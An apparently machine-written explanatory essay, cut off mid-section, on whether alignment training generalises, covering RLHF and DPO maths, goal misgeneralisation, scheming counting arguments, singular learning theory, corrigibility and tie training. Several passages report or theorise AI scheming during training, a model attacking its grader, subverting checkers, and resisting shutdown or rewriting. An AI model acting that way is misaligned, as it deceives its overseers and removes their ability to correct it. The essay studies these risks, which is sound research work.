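# Does AI alignment generalise better when it is structural rather than statistical?

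## The claim that trained good behaviour is brittle, and the claim opposed to it

AI alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend, without doing harm. For large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of this work is training. Developers show a model examples of good answers, or judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust it until its behaviour fits. People then use the model in situations the examples didn't cover, and researchers disagree about how it will behave in them. On the statistical account, trained good behaviour follows regularities in the training examples and lasts only while those regularities hold. On the structural account, good behaviour can come from something general inside the model (a value, a trait, a reason, a way of representing situations) that also operates in situations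 without examples.

### From predicting text to preferring answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web metadata. Prediction still teaches a model a great deal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a story about a man whose former colleague wants his recommendation for a job they both want, a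 model has to represent what each of them wants.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. It usually starts with questions paired with good answers, which teach the model to reply and then stop. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose method later developers built on, needed only about 10,000 such examples.

Preference training comes next, and its data are comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. To turn these picks into something a computer can optimise, developers commonly borrow a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the scores:

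P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to assign the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. The scores are based only on those picks, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that they can depend on spurious features, which merely correlated with quality in the data.

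In the last step the developer adjusts the language model to write responses that score well. The objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses, and π₀ is the same model before this step. E is an average over the training prompts and π's responses to them. The KL divergence measures how far π is from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over π's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. A large β keeps the model close to π₀. Developers want this because the reward model only approximates what people value, and a model optimised too strongly for the score produces bad responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, solves the same problem by adjusting the model directly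 on the pairs, with no separate reward model.

The reward and the penalty in the objective are both averages over training prompts, so neither directly constrains what the model does with prompts unlike those. Its behaviour on such prompts depends on how the changes made in training generalise, which the objective doesn't specify.

### Where the data run out

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and the situations in use. A situation is out-of-distribution to the degree that it differs from those in training. *TPO* (2026), which proposes a more robust version of DPO, describes several forms this shift can take in preference training. Different groups of people may use the model, they may write different prompts, or preferences within one group may change. Standard DPO fits the preference pairs in its training data and does not account for these shifts.

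A model can pass the usual tests and still fail under such a shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the same source, just as a set of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. The team trained networks for medical imaging, language processing and other uses, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The networks scored similarly on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests under other conditions.

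When several solutions fit the data equally well, which one a learner reaches depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Given the numbers 1, 2, 4, one learner continues with 8 because it favours doubling, and another with 7 because it favours gaps that grow by one. Both rules fit the three numbers exactly, so fitting them more carefully can't show which is right.

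The standard illustration is an older result about a small game-playing network, not a language model. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards in training, and the network's bias favoured going right. In a maze from the same paper, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between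 a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had ranked colour above shape.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere. Changing the learner can also help. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent with a different learning algorithm that practised on the altered levels without reward information and still went back for the coin. The example supports both claims, because the agent that ran past the coin had learned a regularity of its training levels, while the agent trained with coins in the last fifth had learned something that held far outside them.

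### The case for a thin layer

People who think alignment is brittle often begin with how little it takes to produce. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) discusses a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis in which a model gets its knowledge and abilities almost entirely from pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. A few examples, changes to a few parameters or even a well-designed prompt can produce much of the alignment. The paper concedes that the hypothesis's terms are vague. Lambert rejects the hypothesis outright because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to call a change of format.

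*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) supports a position between the two claims. A base model given only the shallow part of the change did well enough on safety and toxicity, but fell short of the fully aligned model on mathematics and truthfulness. If that holds generally, safety is precisely the area where a shallow change is enough to pass the test.

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the claim most sharply in *D-STEER*, arguing that DPO teaches models to behave and not to believe. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, and compared its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, before and after training. For almost every prompt, the activations had moved in nearly the same direction. Adding that direction to the base model improved its answers up to a point, and subtracting it from the trained model brought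 back something close to the base model. This shows that the change was simple and easy to undo, but not that it was narrow. A shift that is the same for every prompt is hardly tied to the particular prompts in the training set, and a defender of the structural account could describe it as a general disposition that is easy to turn off.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, offer a more recent counterpart to the coin. They took 351 dilemmas from a safety benchmark and added to each a factual update that made the normally safe option the harmful one. For example, if a process is encrypting a file server, waiting does more damage than killing it. They tested twelve models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a model had chosen the safe option before the update, it stuck with that option afterwards in 32.4% of cases on average,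 compared with 15.1% on commonsense questions with similar changes. Ignorance explains little of this. The researchers asked three of the models what the usual option would now lead to, and the models correctly predicted the harm in 85% of the cases where they had stuck with it.

However, some of the persistence looks like distrust of the update. In a seven-model subset, the rate rose from 25.0% to 44.4% when the prompt described the update as unverified, and fell to 19.9% when the prompt instead included an instruction to work out the best option afresh. The rate also varied between models, from 16.2% for Qwen3-32B to 77.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the failure is very unlikely to be a fixed side effect of safety training itself.

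### The case for something general

Marks and colleagues, at Claude's developer Anthropic, argue that a model learns to simulate many personas, meaning characters with stable traits, as it learns to predict text in pretraining. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer, so the traits carry over to settings the examples didn't cover. They cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen a demonstration. A model that only copied patterns from sample conversations could not do that, but the result doesn't show that a trained value would hold under pressure.

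Anthropic trains Claude partly on this view. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's description of how Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith expect good judgement plus a few well-understood rules to generalise better than rules without explanations. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might learn that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself first, and act that way in other situations. When it announced the document, Anthropic also said that it explains its rules because a model needs broad principles to apply in novel situations. These are a developer's working beliefs, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot.

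### What "structural" refers to

The word covers several things that researchers can vary separately. One is what the trained model computes. Two networks can match on the training set, reach their outputs in essentially different ways and therefore generalise differently, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat*. Another is the prior, meaning what the model already leaned towards before alignment training. Two models with different pretraining may draw different lessons from identical fine-tuning. (A general lean towards simple solutions belongs here too.)

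Developers can also build constraints into the network or into how it updates. *Selective Generalization* lists several for a model that is learning a new task. One keeps the model's internal representations of alignment examples close to what they were, and another removes the part of each update that lies along the direction of alignment training. Limits enforced outside the model, such as filters and permissions, differ because they do not change what it has learned.

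Models learn both "statistical" and "structural" alignment from data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, and so affect the model's internal structure only indirectly. The structure a model learns can also be harmful. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example produces broad bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general bad solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and is more robust to perturbation. The researchers had to add a KL penalty to get the narrow solution.

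### What each account predicts

If good behaviour is statistical, it should weaken as new situations become less like the training examples, and it should fail when two things always occurred together in training but one now occurs without the other. If it is structural, unfamiliarity alone should matter much less than whether the model recognises that its values apply. Its failures should also be consistent across domains, so that a bad trait appears in both medical advice and computer code.

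On either account, more data of the same kind should help little. On the statistical account, each new sort of situation needs its own examples, and there is no end to new situations. Covering more situations matters far less on the structural account once a few well-chosen examples have switched a learner from one general rule to another, as they can. The 2% of levels with randomly placed coins seem to be such a case, though a sceptic can fairly reply that a single video game has relatively few kinds of situation to cover.

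The two claims differ most in what they predict about later training. If good behaviour is a thin layer, later training should wear it away. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that training a model back towards an earlier stage is easier than training it forward, and that aligned models return quickly towards their pretraining once fine-tuning pushes against the alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the explanation as one of volume, since there is far more pretraining data than alignment data and it has a correspondingly stronger pull on the model. That pull would favour alignment if pretraining had given the model good tendencies.

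A trait, by contrast, should survive training on unrelated tasks and change only when new data point to a different character. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports evidence against this, at least for traits that come from stories. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on fictional accounts of AI systems behaving badly, before training it in reasoning. The model behaved worse in situations close to those stories, but this bad behaviour tended to disappear after the reasoning training.

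## Does a bias towards simple solutions favour good values?

When good values and a shortcut fit the training data equally well, inductive bias largely determines which one a model learns. Researchers have tried to work out from general principles which one that bias favours. Most accept that neural networks favour simple solutions, in some sense of "simple", but they disagree about whether good values are simple and whether good values fit the training data best.

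### Counting goals

The pessimistic case starts from the number of possible goals that would lead a model to score well in training. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith considers how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to do this, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score equally well. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the high scorers, and other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. The same argument applies to less dramatic failures, because many goals agree with the intended one on the training examples but few of those agree with it everywhere else.

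Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training set can give any output on new inputs, so the same counting implies that nearly every network should memorise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. The share of those functions that would also get half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet real networks do learn to add. The counting also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

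A network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, in many small steps that each reduce the error on a few examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, ordinary training passed many such solutions and reached 98.5% accuracy on new data. This shows that SGD does not pick at random from all the solutions that fit the training data.

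The count also depends on what one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint anywhere in the disc, so "random" has no meaning until one specifies how the chord is chosen. Similarly, a count over goals needn't agree with a count over network weights. A commenter objects that friendly goals take up a tiny share of nearly any space one might choose, unless someone builds them in. The author replies that most DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily.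 The author still grants that counting is some evidence, and that it becomes weaker the less the count resembles real training, which seems fairer than dismissing it as no evidence.

### Counting with weights

Defenders of the counting argument have repaired it by weighting each goal by its simplicity. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one of them argues that counting and simplicity are equivalent, because a simple function leaves much of the network free to vary and so more settings of the weights compute it. This explains why networks learn to add, but it gives no reason to expect good values. A specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names helpfulness as the goal, and a capable schemer with a random goal would still score well in training.

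Belrose and Pope think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, rather than a separate goal, and that a "goal" is a description people give of the resulting behaviour. They argue that scheming needs chains of if-then reasoning, which they think networks implement poorly. It would also need sudden changes of behaviour on subtle cues, they say, whereas networks favour functions whose output changes little as the input changes. They put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. A defender of the scheming argument replies that anyone worried about powerful AI is already assuming a model that can plan and deceive, so the difficulty of learning those skills no longer counts against scheming. This reply looks stronger now than in 2024, since models have become much better at long tasks. Belrose and Pope also leave open which habits become more influential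 in out-of-distribution situations, which is what the statistical and structural accounts disagree about.

The target may also be larger than the count assumes. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that a model's motives needn't resemble human ones as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the model actually meets, and that many different sets of motives could do this. He admits that this is still hard, because the motives have to generalise correctly the first time a failure would be serious.

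### What human text contributes

A language model doesn't start alignment training from random weights, a point Pope emphasises in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is nearly certain to end humanity, argues that the space of possible minds is vast and that human minds occupy a tiny part of it. Pope expects AI systems to occupy a small part too, close to human minds, because they learn from human writing by a process he considers similar to human learning. He also rejects Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Pope argues that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to attach a reward to, whereas human values appear throughout a language model's training data.

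Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) uses the term "normative prior" for the rough sense a model picks up of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how ideas like help and harm relate. To predict a conversation about a broken promise well, a model has to represent that promises bind people and that someone who makes an excuse accepts that a standard applies. Preference training then selects among patterns that already exist. The essay cites a March 2026 study that compared how well models predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games before and after such training. In games with several rounds, where people reciprocate and retaliate, the base models, which had not had this training, predicted people's choices better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The trained models did better in one-round games.

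That is good evidence that pretraining teaches a model how people behave, but retaliation is part of how people behave. The essay concedes this, and says that models inherit "all of us". It also raises the harder objection that an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't thereby a saint. Developers can try to influence what models inherit, for example by adding texts about well-behaved AI, as in experiments by Tice and colleagues that OpenAI describes. Human text does plausibly make good values easier to learn. A speaker in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026) holds that the most efficient way to become strategically capable involves learning basically all human concepts and making them more coherent. If so, a model has already learned the concept of acting well by the time alignment training begins, and the training only has to connect that concept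 to behaviour.

### Fit against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, makes the trade-off exact. It covers learning systems such as neural networks, in which many different weights can compute the same function. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply it to alignment. They start from Bayesian inference, in which the learner begins with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on n training examples. The posterior probability of a region U of settings is proportional to

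Z(U) = ∫ exp(−n·L(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over all w in U

Here φ(w) is the prior and L(w) is the loss, the average error of the network with weights w on the training examples. A region can have a large Z because its best setting fits very well, or because a great many of its settings fit almost as well. When n is large, and under some technical conditions,

−log Z(U) ≈ n·L + λ·log n

where L is now the loss at the region's best setting. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. A simple solution lies in a broad, flat basin, where moving the weights a little hardly hurts, and has a low λ. The region with the lower total is the more probable one, and the difference between two totals is the logarithm of the odds.

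Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple misaligned solution has L = 0.102 and λ = 20, while a complex aligned solution has L = 0.100 and λ = 60. The aligned solution fits the data better, but its complexity penalty is three times as large.

| Examples (n) | Total, simple misaligned | Total, complex aligned | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 514 | misaligned |
| 20,000 | 2,238 | 2,594 | misaligned |
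| 100,000 | 10,430 | 10,691 | misaligned |
| 248,000 | 25,544 | 25,545 | nearly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 102,276 | 100,829 | aligned |

The misaligned solution remains favoured as long as n / log n is less than the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, which is 40 / 0.002 = 20,000. This is true until n reaches about 248,000. Up to 20,000 examples, more data even increases its advantage. At 100,000 examples the totals differ by about 260, so the odds in its favour are above 10¹⁰⁰ to one, even though the data specify only the aligned solution. An ordinary test would barely reveal the problem, because the two solutions differ in average loss by only 0.002.

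That small gap depends on how often the two solutions behave differently. If they differ on one training example in 100, and the misaligned one loses 0.2 each time, the average gap is 0.002. If they differ on one in 2,000, the gap shrinks to 0.0001 and the crossover moves to about 6.3 million examples. If they differ on one in ten, the crossover drops to about 20,000. If they never differ in training, the simpler solution wins however much data there is. The few CoinRun levels with a moved coin fit this pattern, at least loosely. So if a developer can find cases that separate good values from a shortcut, adding those helps far more than adding more data of every kind.

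The formula is neutral about values. If the aligned solution has the lower λ and no worse a loss, the formula favours it at every n. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the aligned solution to have the higher λ, because human values involve contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions. Even if a developer wrote a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together pointed to a single way of behaving, a model could still learn a shortcut that obeys them on most inputs. They also warn that pruning and quantisation, which shrink a model so that it can run on a phone, tend to reduce complexity at some loss of accuracy and could push the model towards such shortcuts.

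Some simple patterns are dangerous in themselves. One of their examples is a highly capable AI that learns from its data that human decisions are comparatively poor, and sidelines people without openly contradicting them.

Pope and Cosmos Institute would answer that good values are complex only for a learner that has to build them from scratch. The paper doesn't settle this, since it gives no estimate of λ for the values of any real language model. Fine-tuning experiments that measured a preference for general solutions over narrow ones come closer to settling it, but the general solution they found was bad.

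### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

SGD follows a single path through the weights rather than computing a posterior, so the solution it reaches needn't be the most probable one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that, as training goes on, SGD behaves roughly as the posterior would with a growing number of examples. If they are right, training could favour a simple misaligned solution for a long time before moving on, and a developer who stopped before then would ship a misaligned model.

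Their evidence is a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers, the type of network behind language models, had to work out a linear rule from examples in their input. The transformers could do this with a general solution or by memorising the rules seen in training. SGD first approached the general solution, then settled on the memorising one, which had a higher estimated λ. This order matches the theory, and it shows that the simpler solution can be the better one and that longer training can lead away from it. However, linear regression is very different from honesty or harm.

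The theory fits alignment training less well than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions determine what data it sees next, so there is no fixed set of examples to count, and the paper lists this as an unsolved difficulty. Belrose and Pope point out that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is itself a kind of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This gives some support to the view that preference training mostly selects from what pretraining supplied. But this prior is over responses, while the prior φ in the formula is over weights, so the results don't carry over directly.

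Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two objections to their whole programme. The first is that the theory is unnecessary, because machine learning reached its present abilities by trial and error, with almost no understanding of why networks generalise. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to pressures and temperatures that killed people. The second objection is that the link between data, internal structure and behaviour is too complicated to understand, so the effort should go into guardrails and policy. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable patterns inside large models, but admit that the understanding safety requires may be out of reach.

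### When good values don't score best

All of this assumes that the aligned solution has the lowest loss. In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI in August 2026, Bushnaq argues that it usually won't. Real training setups contain wrong labels, bugs, and strategies the designers didn't anticipate. Raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. A model with something like human empathy might spend part of a long run of calculus problems considering whether it should be doing something else, and so score worse than a model with a stranger goal that keeps it on task. A model whose goals truly matched a constitution would pass up some chances to score higher, and training would favour a model that took them.

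The formula gives a worse result here than in the earlier example. The two losses are swapped, so the aligned solution has L = 0.102 and the misaligned one 0.100. If the aligned solution is also more complex, it starts behind and falls further behind with every example. If it is simpler, it leads until about 248,000 examples and stays behind after that. Either way, more data of the same kind eventually makes matters worse. A developer in that position needs better grading or a reason to stop training early. The KL penalty in RLHF is a partial defence of this sort, but it only helps if the starting model was decent.

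Ability doesn't have this problem, according to Bushnaq, because a more capable model gets a lower loss on almost any task. If an engineer means to train a model on weather records and loads Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model still learns something useful. Even fooling a supervisor can teach it to reason better. Good values don't lower the loss on such a wide range of tasks, and a badly designed task can easily train them away.

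His second argument is about what happens after training. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it uses such an answer in a program, the program fails or a simulated bridge behaves oddly, and a capable model traces the mistake and fixes it. Suppose instead that training meant to teach kindness has taught a model to value seeming kind and making people depend on it. The model may notice that it wants people to depend on it, but nothing outside it fails as a result. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already wants. He argues that people are similar. They calm their nerves before an exam because they want to pass, but they feel no need to give up contraception and have children just because evolution selected for having them. The broader claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment is older, and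 Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* is an early source for it.

The argument about self-correction is convincing within its scope, but the strength of the argument about loss depends on whether good values incur 0.002 more loss or almost none. That depends on how carefully people build and grade the tasks, and Bushnaq gives no measurements. Recent failures don't settle the question. Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Mythos describes the model attacking a grader, another AI model, that had rejected its work. Cosmos Institute's interpretation of such incidents is that the model learned from human text to cut corners as people do under pressure. The incidents fit Bushnaq's account equally well, since a training task that rewards getting past the grader encourages a model to cut corners.

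### A model that wants to be corrected

One reply to Bushnaq is that a model could be corrigible, meaning that it values being corrected. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the aim as AI that reliably wants to cooperate with its programmers even though its values aren't yet right. People would then supply the feedback on values that the outside world doesn't. Max Harms, whom Gillen quotes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks that almost-corrigible systems would help their creators make them more corrigible. If so, developers would only have to get this one value approximately right at the start.

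Bushnaq anticipates this reply and argues that someone would still have to give the model a desire to have the values its trainers intended, cleanly enough that this desire outweighs its others. Most other goals conflict with that desire, because the model is unlikely to achieve them if people shut it down or rewrite it.

Gillen doubts the repair process because he expects developers to fix the faults they can detect quite quickly, then run out of faults to learn from while the main problems remain. The formula gives this some support, because a fault that never shows up in the training data adds nothing to the loss, so more training of the same kind gives no reason to remove it. A desire for correction is therefore most useful when the model also reports its own faults, including ones its developers had no way to see. Such a desire may at least be fairly simple. "Help these people find and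 fix what is wrong with you" is short compared with a full account of human values, though a model still has to learn what those people would count as wrong.

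## Why preference learning picks up features that only correlate with quality

Bushnaq's claim that good values seldom have the lowest loss is hard to check on a real language model, because nobody can list everything the model responds to. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study a much simpler learner, where they can calculate the answer. They conclude that preference training generally puts some weight on spurious features such as length or flattery, and that more data from the same source doesn't remove that weight. They also propose a low-effort fix that changes what the data contain.

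### A response as a list of features

Moya and colleagues represent each response as a list of numbers, φ. Some of the numbers are causal features, which determine how good the response is, and the rest are spurious. The learner scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, and training can change only the weights. They also assume that changing a spurious feature while keeping the causal ones fixed would not change anyone's preference.

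DPO looks only at the difference between the winning and the losing response, Δφ. Its loss on one pair is

−log σ(m), where m = β θ̃·Δφ

Here θ̃ is the change in the weights since the start of training, and σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The margin m measures how strongly training has moved the scores in the winner's favour. This loss has no neat general solution, so the paper assumes small margins and replaces the curve σ(m) with the straight line 1/2 + m/4, which is off by less than 0.02 as long as m stays between −1 and 1. Training on unlimited data then settles where

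Σ θ̃ = (2/β) μ

The vector μ is the average of Δφ, so it measures how far winners exceed losers on each feature, on average. The matrix Σ contains the average product of each pair of differences, which shows which features vary together.

### Two sources of spurious weight

With one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, the solution for the spurious weight is

θ̃ₛ = (2/β) · (Σcc μₛ − Σcs μc) / (Σcc Σss − Σcs²)

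The weight can come from either term in the numerator. If winners are longer than losers on average, μₛ isn't zero and length gets weight directly, which the paper calls mean spurious bias. If length and accuracy vary together, Σcs isn't zero and some of the weight that should go to accuracy goes to length, even when winners are no longer than losers on average. The paper proves that either condition gives the spurious feature a nonzero weight unless the two effects cancel exactly.

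Suppose, using invented numbers, that winners exceed losers by an average of 0.5 in accuracy and 0.4 in length. Suppose also that the average squared difference is 1 for each feature and the average product of the two differences is 0.6. The weight on length is then proportional to 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the weight on accuracy to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.26. Length gets about 38% as much weight as accuracy, although it adds nothing to quality.

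Exact cancellation occurs in one ordinary case, when raters judge accuracy alone and length rises linearly with accuracy. In the illustration, winners would then lead by 0.3 in length instead of 0.4, and the weight on length would be zero. A correlation between a spurious feature and quality is therefore not sufficient on its own. The theorem also requires some departure from this case, such as a curved relationship between length and accuracy, and real text probably meets that requirement.

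Stopping training early makes the problem worse. At the first step, the weights move in proportion to μ, so length gets 80% as much weight as accuracy. The ratio falls to 38% as training settles. Even in the case where the effects eventually cancel, length starts with 60% as much weight as accuracy. Since developers often fine-tune for only a short time, the early ratio may matter more in practice than the final one.

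### Why more data does not help

Moya and colleagues divide a trained model's shortfall in new situations into two parts. The first is estimation error, which arises because the training set is finite and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs n grows. The second is the gap between the weights that would be best in the new situations and the weights that unlimited training data would produce. This gap doesn't depend on n. The same division would apply to almost any learner that converges on its training data, so the result matters because of the earlier theorem, which shows that the weights preference learning converges on are generally wrong.

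This problem differs from underspecification because a single solution fits the data best, and that solution is wrong. In Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' formula, the solution that puts some weight on spurious features has the lowest loss, so more examples only strengthen it.

A spurious weight does no harm while the correlation lasts. In the illustration, the average margin on training pairs is 0.53. If the correlation reverses, so that better responses are shorter by 0.4 on average, the margin drops to 0.28. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the team's post about the paper, gives a more worrying example. In training, the best way to appear successful is usually to do the job well. Once a model is capable enough to subvert the people checking its work, it can appear successful without doing the job, and a weight on apparent success then favours subversion.

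### Training on ties

The proposed fix is tie training. Developers add pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and choose the "winner" of each pair by tossing a coin. The loss function doesn't change.

It may seem odd that random labels teach anything. On a tied pair, the causal features are equal, so any margin m comes from spurious features alone. Averaged over the coin toss, the loss is half of

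log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)

which is smallest at m = 0. Suppose the model favours the longer response by a margin of 2. When the coin also favours the longer response, the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12. When the coin goes the other way, the loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. Over many pairs the weight on length shrinks, and the pressure disappears once the model is indifferent.

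In the equation for the weights, ties add only to Σss. The table continues the illustration with ties whose average squared difference in length is 1. Weights are in units of 2/β.

| Share of ties | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Length ÷ accuracy | Margin, same correlation | Margin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
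| 25% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The accuracy weight rises towards 0.5, its value if the learner had no access to length. Ties with larger differences in length have a stronger effect. If their average squared difference were 5, a 25% share of ties would lower the ratio to about 0.09. With many spurious features, the proof needs an extra condition to exclude ties that would strengthen those features overall.

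A developer could instead collect pairs in which the better response is also the shorter one. According to the team's post, such pairs reduce the weight on length faster per example. But developers can build them only for features they have thought of, and too many would teach the model to penalise length. Ties reduce the weight on any spurious feature that differs within the pairs, even if developers haven't identified it.

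### What the experiments found

Moya and colleagues first checked the theory on linear learners, where the spurious weights were close to the predicted values. When margins grew too large for the linear approximation, the simple formula underestimated the weights and needed a correction.

They then trained a small neural network on features that a fixed random function had scrambled together, so that the network couldn't read off which were causal. When they reversed the correlation at test time, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs. The test was severe because one of the spurious features tracked quality with much less noise than the causal features did, so relying on it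 was a sensible way to fit the training data.

In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, had to choose the better of two hotels from written descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Street number, building age, lobby size, number of employees and a few other details did not affect quality, but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training. The team trained one version on 5,000 ordinary pairs and others with ties added to make up 30% of the data.

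| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The versions with ties had more training data, which could explain some of the gain. But both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, and the versions with high-contrast ties scored ten points higher on the reversed test. The flat line in the network experiment is also evidence that more data alone doesn't produce the gain. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data, half as much as when they made up 50%.

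Surprisingly, the model with high-contrast ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. This may be because a small leftover weight on a reversed feature shrinks every margin slightly but changes few choices, whereas a feature that varies at random tips some close choices the wrong way.

### Choosing which ties to use

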